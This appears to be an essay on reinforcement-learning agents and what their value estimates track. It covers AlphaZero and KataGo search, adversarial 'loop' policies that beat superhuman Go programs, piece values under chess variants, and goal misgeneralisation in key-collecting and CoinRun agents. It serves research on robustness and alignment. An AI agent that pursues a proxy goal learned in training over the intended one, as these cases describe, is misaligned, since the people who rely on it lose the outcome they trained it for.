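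Taufeeque and colleagues describe how one of these networks stores its plans. Its internal state consists of many grids, called channels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they show that many channels represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they report that the network encodes the future movements of boxes by location and refines these plans over time. They also replaced its output stage with much simpler probes, which let the agent handle situations outside its training. Researchers can therefore read and use the agent's plans, although nobody programmed it to make them.

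## Superhuman Go programs whose search does not correct a misjudged position

One step of search would have corrected the mistake in nearly all the chess puzzles where Leela's network discarded the winning move. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, disagreed online about how much search can correct such mistakes, and whether these corrections make AlphaZero as a whole a program that aims at its reward.

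Turner had argued in an earlier essay that reward shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming the agent's goal, and he thinks this applies to AlphaZero too. AlphaZero's search mostly looks for moves that make the network's value estimate large. An estimate trained on wins and losses might track winning, but it might also track something that used to go along with winning, such as capturing pieces, or something stranger. Turner agrees that a program would be optimising the reward if most of its strength came from searching on the reward itself. He thinks most of AlphaZero's strength doesn't come from this, since a search of a few hundred positions early in a 200-move game of Go comes nowhere near a finished game.

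Gwern replies that the network is only a cache for the search. Storing earlier results makes a calculation faster without changing what it calculates. If the search tree keeps growing, it eventually contains the whole game, with the actual result at the end of every line, so errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the choice of move. A program that overrates captures will find the lines in which a capture loses and play something else. Gwern adds that programs of this kind readily give up pieces or territory to secure a win. The network also learns its estimates from the reward, so further training corrects them.

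### How long a search can overlook a move

Gwern is right about what happens if the search runs indefinitely. AlphaZero's search formula gives a move with probability P and n visits an exploration bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n), where N counts the visits to the position. As long as P is above zero, the bonus of a neglected move grows without limit as N rises, so the search eventually tries every move and every reply.

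It can take a very long time, though. Suppose that c = 1 and that an unlikely move scores 0.2 below the favourite before the bonus. The search makes its k-th visit to the unlikely move only when P√N / k exceeds 0.2, which means

N > (0.2k / P)²

If P is 0.01, the search first tries the move after 400 visits to the position. If P is 0.001, it first tries the move after 40,000. One visit may also not be enough to correct the estimate. If the move starts an attack that captures a group in eight moves, and the network rates the group as safe until the capture, each early visit adds one position and returns the same wrong estimate. The search needs at least eight visits to the move to reach the capture, and with P at 0.001 the eighth visit comes after 2.56 million visits to the position.

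Averaging delays the correction further. If the first 1,000 visits to a move average 0.9, another 100 that all end in a loss lower the average only to 0.73. KataGo uses a variant of this formula, so its exact numbers differ, but a deep refutation that starts with an improbable move is hard to find for the same reasons.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to defeat it. They estimate that KataGo with 512 visits per move is over 600 Elo points stronger than the best human player.

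The attacker started with random parameters and a much smaller network than KataGo's. It trained much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo (the victim) and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it ran the victim's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Since a beginner would lose every game to KataGo, training began against old, weak versions of KataGo that did not search. Wang and colleagues moved on to stronger versions as the attacker began to win, and later increased the victim's search in steps.

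A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting the victim to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The victim's value output gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning one move before it lost by an average of 86 points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against a victim that used no search.

A small amount of search fixed this error. When the victim used 8 visits per move, the attacker won only 15% of games. A version of the attacker that also simulated the victim's search won 88% at 8 visits, but neither version could exploit a victim that used 32. A single pass led to the loss, so even a tiny search tree could reach the end of the game and replace the wrong estimate with the real result, as expected from Gwern's argument.

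### A loop of stones

Wang and colleagues then stopped the victim from passing while further moves could still change the result, and trained another attacker, which found a weakness that search did not fix.

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker places a small group that looks dead, lures the victim into surrounding it with a closed loop of stones, then surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began its encirclement at move 74 and made the capture unavoidable at move 189. According to the team's Go expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found a move to save the group.

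The victim's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the victim still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after its position can no longer be saved.

Wang and colleagues traced the error to the network by testing it without search. They took a position from a real game and broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone. The change didn't affect which groups could survive or which moves were best, but many versions of the network evaluated the two boards very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like KataGo are poor at evaluating groups that loop back to themselves, which are very rare in normal games.

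Human players could copy the attack. The team's expert learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

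### From no search to a billion visits

The attacker won less often as the victim searched more, but it still won most of its games at the highest budget tested.

| Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The attacker's win rate may decline partly because its predictions of the victim's replies become less accurate as the victim searches more, rather than because the victim's judgement improves. The attacker based these predictions on the victim's network alone. An older version of the attacker that simulated the victim's search exactly won all its test games, but exact simulation takes too much computation to test at large search budgets.

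The team's expert tested the victim's judgement directly by taking ten games it had lost and finding the last position in each where it could still have won. The victim had used 1,600 visits and chosen a losing move every time. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. Search can therefore correct many of these errors with a practical amount of computation.

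However, these games came from an attacker trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were deeper. Wang and colleagues counted the moves from the victim's last chance to prevent the capture to the capture itself in 25 games won by each attacker. The average was 6.4 moves for the older attacker and 8.4 for the final one, playing against 10 million visits. They then gave KataGo 1 billion visits on each of five positions from games that a victim with 1 million visits had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

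The depth of the traps explains part of this failure. The policy output probably adds to it, because it comes from the same network as the value estimate. If the network rates the loop as safe, moves that attack or defend it would look pointless and get low probabilities, so the search would visit other moves instead. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the policy output contributes.

### Three defences

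KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such loops. The original attacker soon stopped beating the new networks when they used even a little search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new attackers against each one.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, in each of which they trained the victim against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved victim. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the type AlphaZero used, with a vision transformer, much as Leela's developers had done in chess. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

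| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions, December 2023 network | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Loop positions, May 2024 network | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

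The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research. All the attackers in the table used some form of the loop. Defending against one fixed attacker took little computation, but the victims did not reliably recognise new variants, even though people find them about equally easy to handle. Training the new attacker in the nine-round test took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim.

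Its collapse at 4,096 visits shows that search can still stop some attacks. Search also helped against the "gift attack", which exploits a different weakness. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did less well than the loop attackers when the victim searched more.

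The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design is not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. AlphaZero learns to recognise a trap by losing to it, but in self-play both sides use the same network. If that network rates a loop as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, so few games end in the loss that would correct the estimate. This weakens the second half of Gwern's argument, that training fixes what search misses, because training corrects only errors that affect the self-play games.

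Gwern offered a similar explanation of the search failures in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. He guessed that the attacks delay the disaster by too many moves for the network to detect it, and that low values may then keep the search from finding it without an extremely large number of visits. He asked for a closer study of where the network and the search go wrong.

### Errors in ordinary games

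The attackers were trained to produce positions that normal games almost never contain, so their win rates don't measure how often KataGo misjudges a position in ordinary play. The loop attacker otherwise plays poorly. It loses to amateurs, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

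Search makes KataGo much stronger in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that its network plays like a weak professional without search, and that 512 visits per move add about 1,760 Elo points. Search must therefore correct many of the network's everyday mistakes.

Researchers can count a program's remaining mistakes only in games where the right answer is known. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) studies the gap between strong and perfect play in two such settings, including Connect Four, which is solved. Go on a full-sized board is unsolved, so a successful attack on a Go program can prove that it makes a serious error but can't show how common such errors are.

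### What remains of the dispute

Gwern's convergence argument describes a search with unlimited time and memory, which no real program has. In practice, search corrected the passing error at 32 visits and most of the older attacker's traps at 500,000, but it failed on all five of the hardest positions even at a billion. The value estimate therefore decides part of the outcome, as Turner says, and a cached value that the search never checks can change which move the program plays.

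Turner also suggests that the estimate may track something other than winning, but these games aren't evidence of that. KataGo loses them because it wrongly predicts who will win, not because it sacrifices won games to build loops. A better test would separate winning from something that usually accompanies it, such as having more pieces, and check which of the two the program's moves favor.

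## What AlphaZero's games and evaluations say pieces and mobility are worth

AlphaZero's reward in chess depends only on the result of the game, so extra pieces and mobility are valuable only insofar as they lead to better results. Two studies from DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, measured how much these advantages are worth. One examined the network's value output, and the other the results of games that AlphaZero played against itself under ten sets of rules.

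### Predicting the value output from chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to predict the network's value output v from familiar chess concepts. This is the same study whose probes detected threats of checkmate. The formula for the prediction was

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a number computed from the position, such as the player's lead in rooks, each w is the weight of that concept, and b is a constant. The tanh function maps any number to the range −1 to 1, and AlphaZero's value output also ends with it. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and chose the weights that brought v̂ as close as possible to v. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at many points during a million training steps.

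In the first test, the concepts were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near the conventional chess piece values. AlphaZero had started from random play, without human games or piece values to learn from.

The second test used six scores from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8: material, imbalance (an adjustment for how different types of pieces interact), king safety, threats, space and mobility. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) defines mobility as the number of legal squares available to the pieces, which is similar to the mobility term in Shannon's formula. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to predict the value output at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and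 mobility became important at about 32,000 steps. Space came later and had a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

### Why material comes first

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, found a similar order before he had seen these results. He reviewed 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version with 16,000 training steps misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost material, while the one with 32,000 steps judged the value of pieces well. The 64,000-step version gave up material for long-term attacks, which its 32,000-step opponent underestimated. The 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted the material that the 64,000-step version offered, defended against the attack, and won with the extra pieces.

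AlphaZero's network might learn the value of material before that of mobility because an extra queen helps even a weak player, while an open diagonal helps only a player who can use it. When neither side can, the side with more mobile pieces wins only slightly more often, so training on the results does little to make the network rate mobility highly.

McGrath and colleagues add an explanation based on search. Early in training, the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all moves, so the search spreads its 800 simulations widely and can't look far ahead. As the probabilities become more selective, the search goes deeper and can detect advantages that take longer to pay off. They also compared the versions in ten tactical openings and ten quieter, positional ones. The 64,000-step version led the 32,000-step version by 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and by 343 in the positional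 ones. That 22-point gap is too small to show much about which skills AlphaZero learned first.

Some of the results used in training came from resignations. In 80% of the training games, a side resigned if the network gave it an expected score of 5% or less, which corresponds to a value of −0.9. A position with a queen missing could therefore count as a loss partly because the network already rated it as lost. AlphaZero played the other 20% of games to the end, so training could correct such judgements.

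### What a piece is worth in one position

McGrath and colleagues stress that their method measures correlation, not cause, so the weights show that the value output rises and falls with material and mobility, but not that the network uses either concept to compute it. A player with mobile pieces often also has more threats and a safer king. Including Stockfish's scores for threats and king safety in the same formula removes some of this overlap, but Stockfish's scores are only rough measures.

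Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed is often impossible. Suppose an opponent can capture a queen that stands between its own king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen off that line would save the queen but expose the king to check, affecting king safety as well as material.

The network also does more than count pieces. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's overall score from the network's middle-layer activations, then looked at the probe's largest errors. In all twelve extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions came halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula could still count the queen in full because its search would account for the capture, whereas the network's activations apparently already reflected the likely loss.

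Removing a piece gives a more direct measure of what it contributes. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of piece x in position P as

value of x = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is an engine's evaluation. They used Stockfish 17 to compute over 12 million such values from grandmaster games, then trained networks to predict them. A network that knew only a piece's type, colour and square gave the same value, 5.39 pawns, to two black bishops on the same square in different positions. A network that also received the full board gave 4.53 pawns to the first bishop, which White's pawns blocked, and 9.50 to the second, which had an open diagonal and supported an attack. The predictions were off by about 0.65 pawns on average, far less than the difference between the two bishops.

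This method changes the position and measures the effect, so it shows what the piece contributes to the engine's evaluation. But the engine is Stockfish, which searches before it gives a score, so the results may not carry over exactly to AlphaZero's value output. The bishop comparison doesn't isolate mobility either, because the second bishop also had a target to attack.

### Piece values under ten sets of rules

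A change in the rules can alter what a piece can do in every position. In a medieval ancestor of chess, for example, the queen could make far fewer moves and was much weaker than it is now. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with a small change to the rules. For every rule set, they had the program play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. They then used the differences in piece numbers to predict the results of the games:

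predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

Here d is a player's lead in pawns (P), knights (N), bishops (B), rooks (R) or queens (Q), and w₀ is a constant. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
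| No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Pawns may also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from their first two ranks | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 |
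| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

AlphaZero's values for ordinary chess are close to the traditional 3 for a knight, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When pawns can move sideways, a knight or bishop is worth only about two pawns, and AlphaZero often traded one for two pawns in its games. Knights and bishops move as before, but their values fall because they are measured in pawns, which have become much more useful.

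The pawn's greater strength doesn't explain the whole change. If only the pawn's weight had changed, the other four values would have fallen by the same proportion. But the queen's value fell by 38% and the rook's by 47%, so unless the difference comes from errors in the estimates, letting pawns move sideways must also have affected how useful the other pieces were.

AlphaZero often used the new pawn moves. In the variant where pawns could move sideways, 11.4% of all moves were sideways pawn moves. When pawns could advance two squares from anywhere, 28.7% of games included a pawn that reached the last rank with a two-square move and was promoted to a stronger piece. Pawns are valuable partly because they might be promoted, so a faster route to promotion makes them worth more. In the variant that let players capture their own pieces, only 0.7% of moves did so, and the piece values hardly changed.

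The variant that limits pawns to one square at a time doesn't fit this pattern. Its pawns are less mobile, so the other pieces should have become more valuable in comparison. The queen's value rose slightly, but the other three fell. Tomašev and colleagues treat the values in this variant as similar to those of ordinary chess. Small differences in the table may be meaningless, but the large drops in piece values when pawns are more mobile are harder to dismiss.

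These values come from game results, not from AlphaZero's value output. They measure how much a piece helps when AlphaZero plays itself at one second per move. Training moves the value output towards the results of similar games, so an accurate network's output would have to reflect the same changes. McGrath and colleagues tested the value output itself, but only for ordinary chess.

### A second queen adds little

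The tanh formula also shows what happens when a player already has more than enough material. Tomašev and colleagues give only the ratios between the weights, so the example below assumes a weight of 0.2 for a pawn. A queen worth 9.5 pawns then has a weight of 1.9. With everything else equal and no constant term, the predicted results are:

| Extra queens | Predicted result | Added by the last queen |
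|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | tanh(1.9) = 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 2 | tanh(3.8) = 0.999 | 0.043 |
| 3 | tanh(5.7) = 1.000 | 0.001 |

The first extra queen almost decides the game. The second adds less than a twentieth as much, because the prediction is already close to 1, the value of a certain win. The same applies to smaller gains. An extra pawn adds 0.197 in an equal position but only 0.014 when the player is already a queen ahead. In general, when the predicted result is v, a small gain in material adds about

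w(1 − v²)

for each unit of material with weight w. The gain is largest when v is 0 and shrinks towards zero as either side approaches a certain win. A pawn is therefore worth most in a close game.

Tomašev and colleagues chose the tanh curve, so their fit doesn't prove that AlphaZero's estimates follow this exact shape. But any estimate with a maximum of 1 must eventually level off as a player's advantage grows. This need not happen in a task without a maximum reward. If a program earned a point for every piece it captured, the second queen would add as much to its score as the first. In an Atari game with no score limit, extra resources can likewise keep raising the player's score.

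### Giving away queens and territory

When the rules let players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero gives up material it no longer needs. It captured at least one of its own pieces in 52.5% of the 10,000 games. It took a pawn in 86.9% of these captures, often to open lines or free squares for other pieces. In about 1% it took its own queen, and Tomašev and colleagues describe most of these as unnecessary moves in won positions.

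Because AlphaZero's training didn't discount later results, a win with a queen and a slower win without one both count as 1. When several moves lead to a nearly certain win, the search gives them almost equal average values. It then spreads its visits largely according to the network's move probabilities, so a small difference in those probabilities can decide which move AlphaZero plays.

AlphaZero showed the same indifference when stalemate counted as a win. It often stalemated its opponent even when it could have given checkmate, and 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate.

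These games are evidence against AlphaZero having a strong preference for keeping its queen whether or not the queen is useful. They don't rule out a weak preference, because Tomašev and colleagues don't report how often AlphaZero could have captured its own queen in a won position but kept it. Comparing the number of captures with the number of opportunities, and with the network's move probabilities, would better test for a preference.

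The same reasoning explains why, as Gwern notes, Go programs give up territory to secure a win. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by thirty. If one move gives a 98% chance of a half-point win and another gives a 95% chance of a thirty-point win, their values are 0.96 and 0.90, so the program should prefer the first. Gwern describes how these programs usually play but doesn't measure how much territory they give up.

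### Pieces given up for activity

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that the program makes its own pieces as active and mobile as possible and restricts the opponent's. They add that it seems to value material less than other engines do, and will sacrifice it early for gains that come much later.

The Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge website gives an example from a game AlphaZero won as Black. AlphaZero let White capture a pawn on the edge of the board while advancing another pawn on the opposite side. This gained space, limited the movement of White's king and bishop, and opened a file Black could later attack through. White still appeared to have chances, but AlphaZero gradually pushed White back and won on move 57.

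Such sacrifices are consistent with the conventional piece values in the two DeepMind studies, because those values are averages over many positions and don't determine whether to keep a particular pawn. If giving up a pawn leaves an enemy bishop trapped behind its own pawns, the bishop may lose more value than the pawn was worth. *PAWN* estimated that an active bishop was worth twice as much as a blocked one.

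A program trained only to win would choose active positions if they win games, so descriptions of AlphaZero's style don't establish that it seeks mobility for its own sake. Its moves come from a search, so they reflect particular lines of play as well as the network's general evaluation of a position. Kramnik's comparison of the training versions suggests that game results also limited AlphaZero's preference for activity, since later versions became better at recognising attacks that would fail.

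### Whether mobility counts for itself

A perfect value estimate would equal the expected result in every position, so mobility could raise it only by improving the player's chances. An estimate with a separate bonus for mobility would be higher in positions where the player is more mobile, even when the real chances of winning are the same.

The DeepMind studies don't make this comparison. Researchers could do so by fitting the same formula to the same positions twice, once to the network's value output and once to the results of games played from those positions. A larger weight for mobility in the first fit would mean that the network overrates it. The two studies come close to such a test for pieces, and the near-conventional values in both give no sign that the network greatly overrates one type of piece relative to another. But one study used positions from human games and the other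 used positions from self-play. Expressing values in pawns would also hide an error that inflated the value of every piece by the same proportion. Tomašev and colleagues didn't estimate a value for mobility.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the calculations of a Leela chess network into features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something specific. One feature responds to squares that the player's bishop can reach. In a sample of positions, 98.7% of the squares where it was active were ones the bishop could reach, and it was active on 85.8% of all such squares. Other features respond to squares that a knight or king can reach. Another tends to become active across the whole board when the network's value estimate is above 0.8.

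Lin and colleagues then changed individual features and measured the effect on the network's move probabilities. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. The researchers found features that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 to later parts of the calculation. The network uses the bishop's mobility in this case to work out whether a specific move succeeds. The network still gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, behind another capture at 35.8%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defence. The experiments measured mobility's effect on moves, so they don't show whether it also adds a general bonus to the value estimate.

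The chess puzzles in which Leela found the winning move and then dropped it are more informative, because they set winning against things that usually go with it. Sandmann and colleagues identified the later layers' preference for safe play by measuring how much each layer's preferred moves would change several of Stockfish's scores:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here c is a score such as king safety, and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. A positive result means the layer tends to give higher probability to moves that raise the score. Early and middle layers favoured threats and attacks on the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

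The value output mostly avoided the policy output's mistake, favouring the winning move in 97% of these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, meaning that the player at some point had less material, relative to the opponent, than at the start. So the value output must have favoured a line with a sacrifice in at least 84% of the puzzles.

That is evidence that this value estimate tracks the chance of winning rather than material when the two conflict, at least in tactical positions where the sacrifice soon brings an advantage. It is weaker evidence about advantages that take forty moves to matter, or about unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that shuffling the starting pieces, which weakened DeepMind's smallest transformer, also lowers the largest one from a rating of 2750 to near amateur level.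 A network can therefore judge familiar positions very well without having learned what its pieces are worth in every arrangement.

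## Keys and chests: a resource still sought when it has no further use

A chess program nearly always has some use for an extra piece, so it is hard to tell whether it values the piece for its own sake. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze game in which a resource can become useless. An agent collects keys and opens chests by moving onto them. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Barnett suggested training the agent where keys are scarce and testing it where they are plentiful. He expected it to learn to collect as many keys as possible, because in training it would come across enough chests along the way.

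Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained the agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting the extra keys earned no reward and delayed the rewards from the chests.

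Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. This agent could still find its way through mazes and pick up keys. Sometimes it was distracted by the row of collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This suggests it was responding to the sight of a key more than to what the key could open.

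### What one more key is worth

Suppose the agent can get k keys in total, counting those it already holds, and c chests remain. If time doesn't matter, it can open min(k, c) chests, so one more key is worth

min(k + 1, c) − min(k, c)

The value of one more key is 1 when there are fewer keys than chests and 0 otherwise. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a fourth key would open a fourth chest. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first three keys are worth 1 each and the other seven are worth nothing.

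Opening a chest lowers both k and c by one, so the difference between them stays the same. An agent trained where chests outnumber keys therefore never holds a spare key. The rules "a key is worth 1" and "a key is worth 1 as long as chests outnumber keys" assign keys the same value in every training maze, and the rewards don't favour the second rule. Langosco and colleagues add that the agent gets feedback from keys more often than from chests, which may make collecting keys easier to learn.

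Collecting spare keys can also have little effect on the agent's total discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose the agent holds three keys and could open the last three chests on steps 10, 20 and 30, for a total of 2.94. A 40-step detour for spare keys lowers the total by about 4%, to 2.83. A time limit can make the loss much larger. If the episode ends after 128 steps, a 100-step detour leaves time for only two of the chests, and the total falls to 1.78.

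### A critic drawn to the wall

Langosco and colleagues measured only the agent's behaviour in the keys-and-chests experiment, but they examined the critic in another game, CoinRun. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

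They compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to predict reward when the agent was near the wall, which was accurate in training because the coin was there. Unlike a key, the wall had never helped the agent obtain the reward.

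The agent's policy and its critic had learned different things. Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's output typically peaked just before the wall, so an agent following the critic should have stayed there or gone back. Instead, the agent walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agents in both games used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a policy and a critic together. PPO uses the critic to improve the policy during training, but the policy alone chooses the actions, without any search. The CoinRun result shows that the policy and critic can learn different things, so we can't tell from the key collector's behaviour whether its critic overrated spare keys. In a system like TD-MPC, which uses the critic to compare plans, the same critic would affect the choice of actions more directly,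 and a planner using the CoinRun critic would probably have stopped at the wall.

### What a short search could correct

Suppose a planner knows the true rewards, simulates five steps and then uses a critic with the errors described above. In CoinRun, suppose the coin is five steps away and the end wall is 30 steps away. Taking the coin scores 10 × 0.999⁴ = 9.96. Running towards the wall scores at most 10 × 0.999²⁹ = 9.71, even if the critic values the wall as highly as a coin, so the planner takes the real coin. It would miss a coin that never came within five steps, because the simulated rewards wouldn't include it and the critic wouldn't value it.

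An overvalued key is harder to correct. Suppose the agent holds one key, the last chest is four steps away, and a spare key lies two steps in the opposite direction. Opening the chest ends the episode. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.999³ = 0.997, while fetching the spare key first delays the reward until step eight and reduces its value to 0.993. The difference is only 0.004, so a critic that overvalues the spare key even slightly can change the decision.

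If the critic adds 0.5 for the spare key and is otherwise correct, the five-step planner compares these two plans:

| Plan | Simulated reward | Discounted estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the chest | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Fetch the spare key, then turn back | 0 | 1.491 | 1.491 |

The planner fetches the key even though its search included opening the chest. Searching a little deeper doesn't help, because the planner can always choose a plan that still holds the spare key when the simulation stops. Waiting loses only a thousandth of the reward per step, so the horizon would have to exceed 400 steps before the planner rated waiting below opening the chest. Simulating to the end of the episode would also correct the error, because by then no future rewards remain to be estimated and the spare key has earned nothing.

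In these examples, search corrects the critic only when it looks far enough ahead to find evidence that the critic is wrong. For the coin, that evidence is a reward a few steps away, but for the spare key it is the absence of a reward, which may not become clear until the episode ends. In Go, an opponent can force the agent to play out a position it has misjudged, whereas nothing in the maze forces it to discover that a key is useless. A planner like MuZero would have the added difficulty of learning the rewards from the same mazes, where spare keys never occurred.

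### Letting the agent meet useless resources

A more direct remedy is to include such situations in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

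Shah and colleagues also studied a resource that loses its use during an episode. Their agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Once all the monsters are gone, shields are useless.

Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their preference for shields was only partial. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often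 as an agent moving at random.

The key task needed more varied training than CoinRun did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the task on a 13×13 grid with a limit of 128 steps. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent could see the whole maze and its own keys, so it had enough information to recognise a spare key. Agents trained in the ordinary way with PPO for 400 million steps still failed until about 10% of their training mazes resembled the test mazes. In the test, agents that earned less reward tended to carry more keys.

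Conversely, agents trained only on mazes with many keys did poorly when keys were scarce. This fits the calculation above, since what an agent learns about keys depends on how useful they were in training.

### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

Ordinary training can neglect rare situations because it maximises the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes have spare keys. A policy that fails completely in those mazes loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop improving the policy before it corrects the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as good enough if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

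They propose training on regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return. It measures how much better the best possible policy would have done in the same level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. A key collector has high regret in mazes with few chests, so the adversary should keep selecting such mazes until the agent stops wasting time on spare keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels.

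The practical results depended on how well the adversary could measure regret. ACCEL, the most flexible method tested, stores high-regret levels and edits them slightly to produce more. With exact regret, ACCEL avoided the failure at every positive share of many-key mazes tested, down to 0.001%. Calculating exact regret required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze, which would be impractical in most real tasks.

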